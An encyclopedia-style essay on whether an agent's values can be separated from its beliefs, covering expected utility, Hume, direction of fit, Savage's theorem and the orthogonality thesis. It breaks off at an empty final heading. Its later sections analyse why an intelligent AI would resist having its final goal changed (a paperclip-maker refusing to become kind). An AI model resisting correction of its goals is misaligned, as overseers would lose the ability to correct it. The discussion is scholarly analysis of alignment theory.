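# Separating an Agent's Values from Its Beliefs, and the Independence of Goals and Knowledge

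## What it would mean to separate what an agent wants from what it believes

An agent, in philosophy and decision theory, is anything that chooses between courses of action. People are the standard case, but animals, firms and computer programs can count too. We usually explain what an agent did by citing something it wanted and something it believed. For example, a man crossed the road because he wanted a coffee and thought the café on the other side was open. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether wants and beliefs can be separated, and some of that disagreement is about what separating them would mean.

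A neighbour who sees a woman pick up her umbrella before a long walk can't tell from that alone what she wants and believes. The obvious explanation is that she wants to stay dry and expects rain. But she might expect sunshine and want shade, or think rain unlikely but hate getting wet so much that a slight chance is enough. Or she might be returning the umbrella to a friend who lives along the route.

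Desires and beliefs produce actions only in combination. A desire to stay dry leads someone to carry an umbrella only if she also thinks it might rain, and that belief leads her to carry one only if she wants to stay dry. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made this point, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "the intentional circle". It is a problem for any attempt to define a desire by listing the behaviour that goes with it, because that behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs. The definition of a desire therefore has to mention beliefs, and the definition of a belief has to mention desires. The philosopher Ned Block extended the argument to sensations, since someone may wince because of a pain or because of an overwhelming wish to seem to be in pain.

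### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, also called a "value" or "intrinsic desire", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because the agent believes it leads to a final goal, which is how the woman wants to have the umbrella with her. An agent can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep worrying if the child didn't.

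How instrumental goals arise is fairly uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes how an agent that wants some end, and reasons that a certain step would make that end more likely, comes to want the step as well. The more a rational agent wants the end and the more useful the step seems, the stronger the new desire is.

Instrumental goals therefore change with beliefs. If the forecast clears, the woman stops wanting the umbrella, but nothing she wants for its own sake has changed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns, but usually to have reason to keep its final goals. Since an instrumental goal depends on a belief, the interesting question is whether final goals can be separated from beliefs. In practice it can be hard to say which goals are final.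 Staying dry looks final in the umbrella case, but the woman may want to stay dry only because she is afraid of catching a chill.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose, represents an agent's beliefs with credences and its desires with utilities, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Most decision theorists today take utility to measure preference, whatever the preference is for. Utility need not track pleasure or money, and a person can assign high utility to giving money away.

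The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of (credence in the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a numerical version of the umbrella decision. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry and has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if it doesn't and the walker is dry with free hands.

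- Taking the umbrella: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 5) = 5
- Leaving it at home: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

So she should take the umbrella. If her credence stays at 0.6 but the three utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for being dry with free hands, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

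The two sets of utilities are spaced differently. In the first, carrying the umbrella sits halfway between the worst outcome and the best. In the second, it sits only a third of the way up, which means that she minds carrying the umbrella more, relative to getting wet. Only this relative spacing affects her choices, so doubling every utility or adding 7 to each would change none of them. The spacing also determines how confident of rain she must be before the umbrella is worth taking. This threshold is the gap between free hands and carrying, divided by the gap between free hands and getting wet. It is 5/10, or 0.5, with the first utilities and 4/6, or about 0.67, with the second. Trying a few other credences gives the following pattern.

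| Credence in rain | Utilities 5, 0, 10 | Utilities 4, 2, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | leave it (6 against 5) | leave it (5.6 against 4) |
| 0.6 | take it (5 against 4) | leave it (4.4 against 4) |
| 0.8 | take it (5 against 2) | take it (4 against 3.2) |

A neighbour who sees her take the umbrella can't tell whether she has a credence of 0.6 in rain and the first set of utilities, or a credence of 0.8 and the second set. If she leaves it at home the next day, she may have become less sure of rain, or she may now mind carrying the umbrella more.

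Real people often depart from the expected utility rule, though this alone doesn't settle whether they ought to follow it. If an agent's preferences do satisfy certain consistency rules, some pair of credences and utilities will reproduce them. Decision theorists call such a pair a representation of the agent. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, object that an agent can be represented this way without having those credences and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the same agent also fits a description on which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it fails to maximize expected utility. Deciding which description is right would therefore take evidence beyond the agent's preferences.

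### Five senses of "separable"

Arguments about whether wants and beliefs are separable often stall because people use "separable" to make at least five different claims.

Beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state, and philosophers usually distinguish them by their "direction of fit." A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. Suppose a woman believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If the day stays fine, her belief was mistaken, but if she gets soaked, her desire is unfulfilled rather than mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on what the metaphor of fit literally means. Some discuss states that would have both directions of fit ("besires"), and others hold that to desire something is to believe it good.

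*Free combination* is the claim that any goal could go with any body of knowledge. It concerns the range of possible agents and implies little about how any one of them works inside. Two walkers could agree on every fact about tomorrow's weather and want opposite things from it. The best-known claim of this type is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand.

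*Identifiability from choices.* In this sense, an agent's values and beliefs are separable if someone who observed enough of its choices could work out both its utilities and its credences. A quantity is identifiable from evidence if only one value of it fits that evidence. Seeing an agent take an umbrella once doesn't identify both its utilities and its credences, but the hope is that many varied choices would. How far they do depends on what the observer assumes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent's utilities may depend on whatever it has just observed, then any behaviour fits an agent with no beliefs about the world, because the observer can suppose that it likes doing exactly what it did. The paper therefore assumes that utility depends only on the act and the true state of affairs.

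Even with helpful assumptions, being able to separate wants from beliefs in principle may not help much in practice. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated agents choosing under uncertainty and tried to recover their settings from the choices. The method could measure how closely an agent's choices tracked expected utility, but it could barely separate beliefs from utilities, because a shift in one offsets a shift in the other. Helzner then added choices that didn't depend on the agent's beliefs, which in theory is enough to identify the utilities. At realistic sample sizes, this left the range of uncertainty around the utilities less than 1 per cent narrower than the same number of ordinary choices did.

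*Separate storage* means that the mechanism producing the behaviour keeps goals in one place and beliefs in another. In a thermostat, a dial holds the target temperature and a thermometer supplies the reading, so anyone can turn the dial without touching the thermometer. By contrast, a card by the front door that reads "rain forecast: umbrella; otherwise: none" has no separate entry for what the woman wants or for how likely she thinks rain is, even though following it would reproduce many of her choices.

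Theories of mind differ on whether we should expect to find desires inside an agent. For functionalists, a desire is an internal state that plays a certain causal role, so it makes sense to look for one. Timothy Schroeder goes further and identifies desires with a mechanism of reward-based learning, which in humans is the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson hold that a desire belongs to the whole organism, which has it because it behaves in ways that others can make sense of. On that view, a person could have real beliefs and desires without a separate store for either.

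*Independence under learning.* New information changes an agent's beliefs but not its final goals. Suppose the woman has the first set of utilities and hears a better forecast, which lowers her credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.4. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella rises from 4 to 6, so she now leaves it, even though her utilities are the same as before.

Bostrom distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about what their values are. His example of the first is someone who decides to have a child, doesn't particularly care for children at the time, and predicts that they will come to value this child for its own sake. The second is also common, he notes, since people often don't know precisely what they want. The two can be hard to tell apart. A walker who gets caught in a downpour and finds that she enjoys it may have discovered an old taste or acquired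 a new one. On one view, an agent's true goals are whatever it would want if it knew more, so some apparent changes of goals are really discoveries.

One of these claims can be true of an agent while another is false. For example, a machine might keep its goals in one file and its beliefs in another, while someone who sees only its choices cannot work out what either file contains.

### Why the separation matters

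To correct a person's mistakes without overriding their aims, we need some way to tell the two apart. If the woman wants to stay dry and wrongly expects sun, a friend who insists she take the umbrella is correcting a mistake, but if she likes walking in the rain, the friend is overriding her aims. Developers face a similar problem with machines. Yamin and colleagues describe a medical AI that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating each question as a burden on the patient, and the two faults need different remedies.

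A machine built to serve someone's aims while knowing more than they do has to take the aims from the person and the facts from elsewhere. If it copied the person's choices, it would copy their errors too. Yet those choices may be most of its evidence about the person's aims. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes an example in which a machine learns a person's tastes from 30 of their preferences. The learned utility function yields the same preferences as the person's but is a different function, and more data of that kind would never fully remove the difference.

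Such a difference can be harmless, as when one function is just the other doubled. It matters when several pairs of credences and utilities fit the person's choices and the machine replaces the person's credences with better ones. Suppose the machine has seen the woman take her umbrella and knows that the chance of rain is 0.6. If her own credence was also 0.6 and she has the first set of utilities, the machine should hand her the umbrella. If she had overestimated the chance at 0.8 and has the second set, it should tell her to leave the umbrella at home.

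## The view that belief and desire are distinct

Philosophers who sharply distinguish belief from desire usually trace the distinction to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Mathematical reasoning deals only with relations between ideas, and a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Reasoning about causes shows what leads to what, but this knowledge makes no difference to someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect. In Hume's view, the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it.

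Hume added that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, so reasoning can't resist a desire either. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He used "passions" to mean desires and emotions. He suggested that people think they feel reason restraining them because some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, disturb the mind so little that we mistake them for reasoning.

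Hume's second argument was that a passion can't be false or conflict with reason. A belief is a kind of copy of the world and is false when it doesn't match the world, but a passion copies nothing. On this view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Hume thought that when we call a desire unreasonable, the fault lies in a belief that comes with it. If he longed for a fruit because he thought it delicious, and someone convinced him that it wasn't, the longing would stop.

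The weak point in Hume's argument is his claim that passions represent nothing. A desire to stay dry is about staying dry, just as a belief that one will stay dry is. Modern followers of Hume usually accept that desires are about something, and try to distinguish them from beliefs by what happens when the state of mind and the world don't match.

### Direction of fit

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might be identical, but they serve different purposes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective corrects the list. If it doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are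 like the shopper's.

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) tried to replace the metaphor with a plain description of how the two states behave. When someone has a perception with the content that *p* is not the case, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes the person to bring *p* about. For example, a gardener who believes the soil is damp will stop believing it when she sees dry earth. If she wants the soil to be damp, she will still want this after seeing the dry earth, and will be disposed to water it.

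Smith used this description to argue for the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that every motive consists of a desire together with a suitable belief. He reasoned that having a motive means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Only desires are states of that kind, so beliefs alone can't motivate.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raised a dilemma about Smith's use of the word "perception". If perceiving that the road is wet includes believing that it is wet, then Smith has used belief to define belief. If it means only that the road looks wet, the definition wrongly excludes some beliefs. An experienced driver who sees a shimmering puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Sobel and Copp argue that the definition also excludes some desires, such as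 that of a football fan who wants whichever team she currently supports to win, but stops wanting this when the team starts losing.

A defender of Smith can answer that a tendency may exist without showing itself. Sugar is soluble even if it fails to dissolve in saturated water. Law (2007) rejects this reply in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, using the example of a teacher who draws two lines, measures them to check that they are equal, and then adds the arrowheads that make one look longer. The teacher still believes that the lines are equal, and there seems to be no reason to think this belief has even a suppressed tendency to disappear.

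These cases count against Smith's definition more than they count against the distinction. They work as counterexamples because we can easily tell that the driver has a belief and the fan has a desire. Sobel and Copp think that beliefs and desires may well differ in their causal roles, but they expect the difference to involve many roles, such as the inferences each state leads to, rather than a single test.

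Another way to rescue direction of fit is to define it by how a state of mind *ought* to respond, or by what it gives a person reason to do. Gregory (2012) takes this approach in *Changing direction on direction of fit*. According to Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Gregory proposes that a state is a desire that *p* if, when *p* is false, it gives the person a subjective reason to make *p* true. The fan's desire meets this condition while it lasts, even if she quickly drops it.

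Sobel and Copp object that accounts like this get the explanation backwards. They argue that a belief ought to follow the evidence because it is a belief, so something else must already make it a belief. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* defends the normative reading against Sobel and Copp but warns that it may require Humeans to give up more than they want to. Kantians, who hold that reason can motivate by itself, can accept it too.

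Smith's argument requires direction of fit both to distinguish beliefs from desires and to show that no single state could be both. Law thinks the normative reading fails to show the latter, because one state can be subject to two kinds of norm. If someone offers you a fortune for believing that pixies are marching along the wall, you have evidence against the belief and a financial reason to keep it. The example doesn't quite show that a belief can also be a desire, since believing in pixies for money gives you no reason to go and find some. But Law is right that a difference between two properties doesn't prove that nothing could have both.

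### The same belief without the desire

Humeans also argue that belief and desire are distinct because, for any belief, we can imagine someone who has it but lacks the desire that usually goes with it. This is easy to accept for beliefs about the weather but harder for moral beliefs, because someone who sincerely thinks she ought to visit her sick mother normally feels some pull to go.

Smith's main example is depression, which he says can remove a person's motivation without changing their view of what is worth doing. Bromwich (2009) replies in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* that this assumes what Smith needs to prove. Depressed people may say they still hold their moral beliefs, but studies of clinical depression find distorted thinking as well as lost motivation, so their beliefs may have changed too.

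That reply weakens the example but doesn't remove the problem. Even if a depressed daughter's thinking is distorted in general, she may still believe she ought to visit. The Humean needs only one possible case in which someone keeps the belief but loses the motivation, so the opponent has to show that the belief is damaged in every case where the motivation is lost.

Bromwich has a better answer to Smith's charge that a state with both directions of fit would be incoherent. It would be, if it had to vanish and persist in response to the same perception. But a belief that adultery is wrong could give way to good counterarguments and, while it lasted, dispose the person to be faithful. It responds to evidence about one thing and produces action aimed at another. So conceivability supports the claim that the two *can* come apart, but it doesn't show that every motive contains a separate desire.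 (David Lewis tried to rule out one rival, that desires are beliefs about what is good, with a proof in decision theory.)

### Sinhababu's defence

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human beings, and thinks that agents with a different psychology are possible. He holds that human action requires a desire, and no mental state beyond that desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He adds that reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from a desire, and points out that without this addition, reason would look more like the master of the passions than their slave.

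Critics complain that Humeans make their theory true by definition when they use "desire" for whatever moved the agent. Sinhababu therefore lists other features that identify a desire. It directs attention to things the person associates with its object. It brings pleasure when its object becomes more likely and displeasure when its object becomes less likely. Vivid images of the object strengthen it. It also comes in two forms: positive desire, which brings delight or disappointment, and aversion, which brings relief or anxiety.

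He uses the last point to explain the sense of duty. A teacher has promised to return students' papers in the morning and turns down a party to mark them. She says she is doing what she has to do, not what she wants, which seems to show that something other than desire moved her. Sinhababu explains that she has an aversion to breaking her promise. This would explain why she feels anxious at the thought of facing the students empty-handed and would be relieved if someone released her from the promise.

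His other main case comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up in comfort and knows only vaguely that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers with lung disease, low pay and employers who break up their unions. She is shocked and begins to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her awareness of the workers' suffering gave her a new motive that didn't depend on any earlier desire.

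Sinhababu takes her shock as evidence that she already had an aversion to people suffering. Nothing in her sheltered life had triggered it, just as someone can care very much about a parent's safety and still go for days without thinking about it. He also imagines Pinkerton, who sees the same film and understands the workers' situation as well as she does. Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak, so he looks for a summer job helping management break the union.

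The example of Pinkerton shows how the same information can lead to opposite actions, but it doesn't settle what happened to Roberta. As Sinhababu acknowledges in a note, his opponents could trace the difference between the two to some other motivating state. They could also say that a new moral belief caused both Roberta's shock and her leafleting. He answers that the Humean explanation is simpler. Everyone needs desires to explain hunger and thirst, and aversions to explain why a man surrounded by bees moves away. If those states can also explain Roberta and the teacher, we have no reason to add another kind of motive. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how simple we should expect human motivation to be.

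### Savage's theorem

Decision theory also separates belief from desire, treating credences and utilities as distinct quantities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent's preferences can determine both. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain that earlier theorists had assumed one quantity to find the other. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took the value of money for granted and worked out credences from bets, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed probabilities and worked out utilities.

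In the older method, John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens. Patrick then decides whether John must buy the ticket at that price or sell it. Suppose John's credence in the event is 0.25. If he names $40, Patrick can make him buy, and he expects to lose $15 on average. If he names $10, Patrick can make him sell, and he again expects to lose $15. Only at $25 does he expect to break even either way:

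(0.25 × $75) − (0.75 × $25) = 0

His price therefore reveals his credence if each dollar matters equally to him and he expects Patrick to judge the odds as he does.

Savage's theory starts from *states*, which are the ways the world might be, *consequences*, which are what can happen to the agent, and *acts*, which are rules that assign one consequence to each state. It assumes neither probabilities nor the value of money. Savage gives the example of a man finishing an omelette, which *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) also uses. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten.

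| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The only evidence about the agent is how he ranks acts, and Savage's seven axioms, P1 to P7, restrict that ranking. P1 requires that he can compare any two acts and does so consistently. P2, the "sure-thing principle", requires him, when comparing two acts, to ignore any state in which they have the same consequence. P5 rules out an agent who is indifferent to everything. P6 requires that events can be divided so finely that changing what happens in one piece never reverses a strict preference. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

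Pawitan and Lee describe P3 and P4 as the pillars supporting the separation of belief from value. Under P3, the ranking of consequences doesn't vary with the state, so someone who prefers $100 to nothing must prefer it whichever horse wins the race. Under P4, the ranking of events by likelihood doesn't vary with the prize, so someone who would rather have $100 riding on horse B than on horse A must still choose B when the prize is $200.

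Together they allow an observer to infer beliefs from choices. Suppose the woman with the umbrella can have $100 if it rains tomorrow, or $100 if a ticket drawn from a box of 100 is among the first *n*. She doesn't care which ticket she bets on, so she must think them equally likely. With 55 winning tickets she prefers to bet on rain, with 65 she prefers the box, and at 60 she is indifferent. Both bets pay the same prize, so her preference depends only on which she thinks is more likely to win, and her credence in rain is 0.6. By P4, the switching point must stay at 60 if the prize becomes $200.

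The tickets can then measure her utilities. She chooses between carrying an umbrella for certain and a draw in which *n* tickets leave her dry with free hands and the rest leave her wet. If she is indifferent at 50 tickets, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes. Her neighbour can also use these answers to rule out a credence of 0.8 combined with a stronger dislike of carrying the umbrella, because she would then have switched at 80 tickets in the bet on rain and at about 33 in the choice about the umbrella.

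Savage's theorem may show how an ideally consistent agent's beliefs and values separate, but it doesn't apply to someone whose preferences violate its axioms, and many people's do. The economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain money. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. No utilities for the three amounts are consistent with both choices, which together violate P2. Savage first chose as most people do, then decided that he had made an error and reversed the second choice.

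If an agent satisfies the axioms, the theorem guarantees that there is a probability measure over states and a bounded utility function over consequences such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability measure is unique. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so the relative sizes of the utility differences between consequences are also fixed.

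This uniqueness holds only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. P3 requires only that the consequences have the same order in each state, so the differences between them can matter more in some states than in others. Suppose the woman's credence in rain were 0.5, but every difference between consequences mattered 1.5 times as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. If $100 on a dry day is worth 1, the bet on rain would be worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the bet on 60 tickets would be worth the same, 0.6 × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75. She would make all the same choices as before, so Savage's method would still assign her a credence of 0.6.

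To compare consequences apart from states, Savage also assumed that for every consequence there is an act that produces it in every state. In the omelette case, this means an act that yields a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who has to put a value on arriving by plane when the flight has been cancelled. They prove that if the theory deals only with acts that have finitely many possible consequences, it needs just two acts that each give the same consequence in every state, one better than the other, such as receiving $100 whatever happens and receiving nothing whatever happens. Even then, the agent's credences are unique only if each of those consequences has the same value in every state.

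## The view that any goal can go with any level of knowledge

If Hume was right that reasoning alone can't produce a desire, two agents could agree about every fact and still want different things, however much they knew. Bostrom turned a similar idea into a claim about possible minds, particularly artificial ones, and named it the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly every point on a graph with those axes would stand for a possible agent.

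Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and so count as intelligent.

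The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

### Why the thesis doesn't depend on Hume

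Hume's theory would support the thesis, because it implies that beliefs about what is good can't motivate anyone by themselves. But Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent's existing desires might be strong enough to outweigh any motivation its beliefs produced. An agent might be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it resembled a belief or a desire.

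Bostrom's thesis that any goal can go with any level of intelligence is weaker than the claim that any goal can go with any body of knowledge. Suppose that anyone who fully understood why cruelty is wrong would lose the wish to be cruel. A cruel agent could still be a superb planner as long as it lacked that understanding, so Bostrom's thesis could still be true. But the claim about knowledge would be false, because no agent could have that understanding and still want to be cruel.

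### Weak and strong forms

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between a weak and a strong form of the thesis. Both concern tractable goals, meaning ones that an agent could work out how to pursue. Making paperclips is tractable, but making the number of apples on a table both even and odd isn't. The weak form holds that for any tractable goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that it is harder to build than any other intelligent agent only to the extent that the goal itself is difficult.

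Neither form implies that all goals are equally likely. The thesis could be true even if 99 out of every 100 highly intelligent agents were kind. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. The essay *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that "orthogonality" is a poor name, because the usual arguments concern what logic and physics allow and the word has no natural statistical meaning.

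The thesis also does not say that goals stay fixed while an agent learns. Armstrong says he is concerned with which agents could exist, not with how an agent's goals change over time. Bostrom expects agents to keep their final goals, but he lists several exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or discard part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

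The strong form of orthogonality is more demanding. If an agent that wanted paperclips had special trouble keeping that goal as it improved itself, while an agent that wanted to be kind had none, Arbital would count this as evidence against orthogonality.

### The number of possible minds

The simplest argument for the thesis is that a great many kinds of mind are possible. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains that were nearly identical in structure, though the two seem utterly different to us. All human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, so what people want is a poor guide to what minds in general could want.

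Arbital argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. Each of them is a chance for the claim that *some* mind has a given property to be true, and for the claim that *no* mind has it to be false.

The problem with this argument is that it also suggests that some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may exist, but it may also be bad at many other things. Similarly, a mind that wants only paperclips might exist but not be intelligent enough to make many. Arbital accepts that, for a sceptic, the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

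### Making paperclips for pay

Suppose that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty predicting how many paperclips various plans would produce and searching for a plan that produced a lot. We would also remember to eat and to do useful research, since both would lead to more paperclips.

The questions we would be answering are factual, and the answers don't depend on why we want to know. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore answer the same questions and act on the answers. According to Arbital, it could do at least as well without pay as we could if we were paid.

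This argument supports the strong form better than the size of mind space does, because it is about how well the agent would perform. Its weakness is that the people working for the aliens would still have all their other desires, including curiosity, which would lead them to discoveries they weren't looking for, and fear, which would keep them away from dangerous machinery. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have to work out that exploring and being careful were worthwhile.

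Arbital answers that if curiosity leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent agent will know this as well as we do and will investigate in order to make more of them. This argument is convincing for an agent with plenty of time to think, but an agent with less time might do better if it simply enjoyed finding things out.

### Armstrong's constructions

Armstrong tries to show how someone could build intelligent agents with unusual goals. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward we specify. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving a similar agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. The designer couldn't exist either, but if it could succeed at this task, then such a machine is possible.

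Anyone who rejects the thesis must say that, for some goals, this designer would fail, and so would a human society with huge resources and a million years to try. These consequences make the denial sound extreme, but they add little independent support for the thesis, because if no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then nobody could design one. Armstrong acknowledges that the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is.

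Armstrong's more practical constructions begin with the variety of human goals, which already include those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. People also have a far wider range of instrumental goals than final ones. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the threatened worker and the gunman in a single machine, where one component measures progress on the task and punishes the other if there isn't enough. The machine as a whole then pursues the task as its final goal, provided it can measure progress.

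He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level agent could ask the oracle what each option would lead to, then choose the one whose results it preferred. Suppose the oracle predicts that a factory would produce a million paperclips and a bakery would feed 50,000 people. An agent that wanted paperclips would build the factory, and one that wanted to feed people would build the bakery, although both had the same information.

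The combined system can choose only among the options the agent thinks to ask about, but this limits the baker as much as the paperclip-maker. A bigger worry is that an oracle with its own goals might mislead agents whose goals it opposed, so the argument works only if the oracle answers every agent honestly. If such an oracle is possible, it is hard to see why great predictive ability should be available only to agents with good goals.

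Armstrong separates two ways the thesis could fail for machines humans might build. Under "convergence", every superintelligent machine would end up with one of a few goals. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals would be out of reach. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who knew about it would try to prevent it, and it would happen only if they failed every time. He admits that this reasoning is weaker against incompleteness, and that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines we could build but don't prove it.

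### Whether an agent would keep its goal

Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he opposes murder and expects that taking the pill would lead to more of it. Arbital uses this example to argue that an intelligent paperclip-maker would turn down the chance to become kind, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips resulted, and it would make fewer if it were kind.

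A critic might object that this would make every belief equally permanent, since someone who thinks the sky is green expects that coming to think it blue would mean believing something false. But an agent that wants accurate beliefs has a reason to look at the sky and change its mind if it sees blue. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to let what it sees decide whether it keeps wanting them.

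In exceptional cases, an agent's final goal gives it reason to adopt a different one. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip-maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it obeys, its captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The paperclip-maker changes its final goal because that is the best way to get paperclips.

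Arguments like these show that an agent with a clear final goal would usually try to keep it, but not that it would succeed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited resources. These might be goals about the agent's own sensory input, which are easier to supervise than goals about the outside world.

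In an exchange on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip-maker could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. He was 99 per cent confident in it. Christiano thought this was far too confident even if the standard were lowered to 50 per cent, though he would then call the thesis "very likely". The strong form can therefore be nearly true if some goals make an agent only slightly less efficient.

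### Whether moral knowledge would change an agent's goals

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are objectively true. Some of them think that an agent that knew enough would come to want what is right. On this view, an agent that really understood what suffering is like, and why it is bad, would stop wanting to cause it.

Häggström points out that moral realism refutes the orthogonality thesis only if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truth and, once it knows that truth, must be moved to act on it. Philosophers dispute moral realism and both of these conditions. Someone who accepts objective moral truths can still accept the orthogonality thesis by denying that everyone who knows those truths must care about them.

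Bostrom replies that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, an excellent planner might lack the ability to understand them fully. This protects his thesis about intelligence but concedes that some knowledge might exclude some goals. Arbital goes further and describes a paperclip-maker that can predict with great accuracy what people will say and think about morality, has no gaps in the rest of its knowledge, and makes paperclips anyway. A realist can answer that predicting what people say about cruelty isn't the same as understanding why it is wrong. The two sides would then agree about everything the machine can do but still disagree about whether it understands morality.

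The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström, who defends this view, why a superintelligent paperclip-maker couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

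### Whether one notion of intelligence is enough

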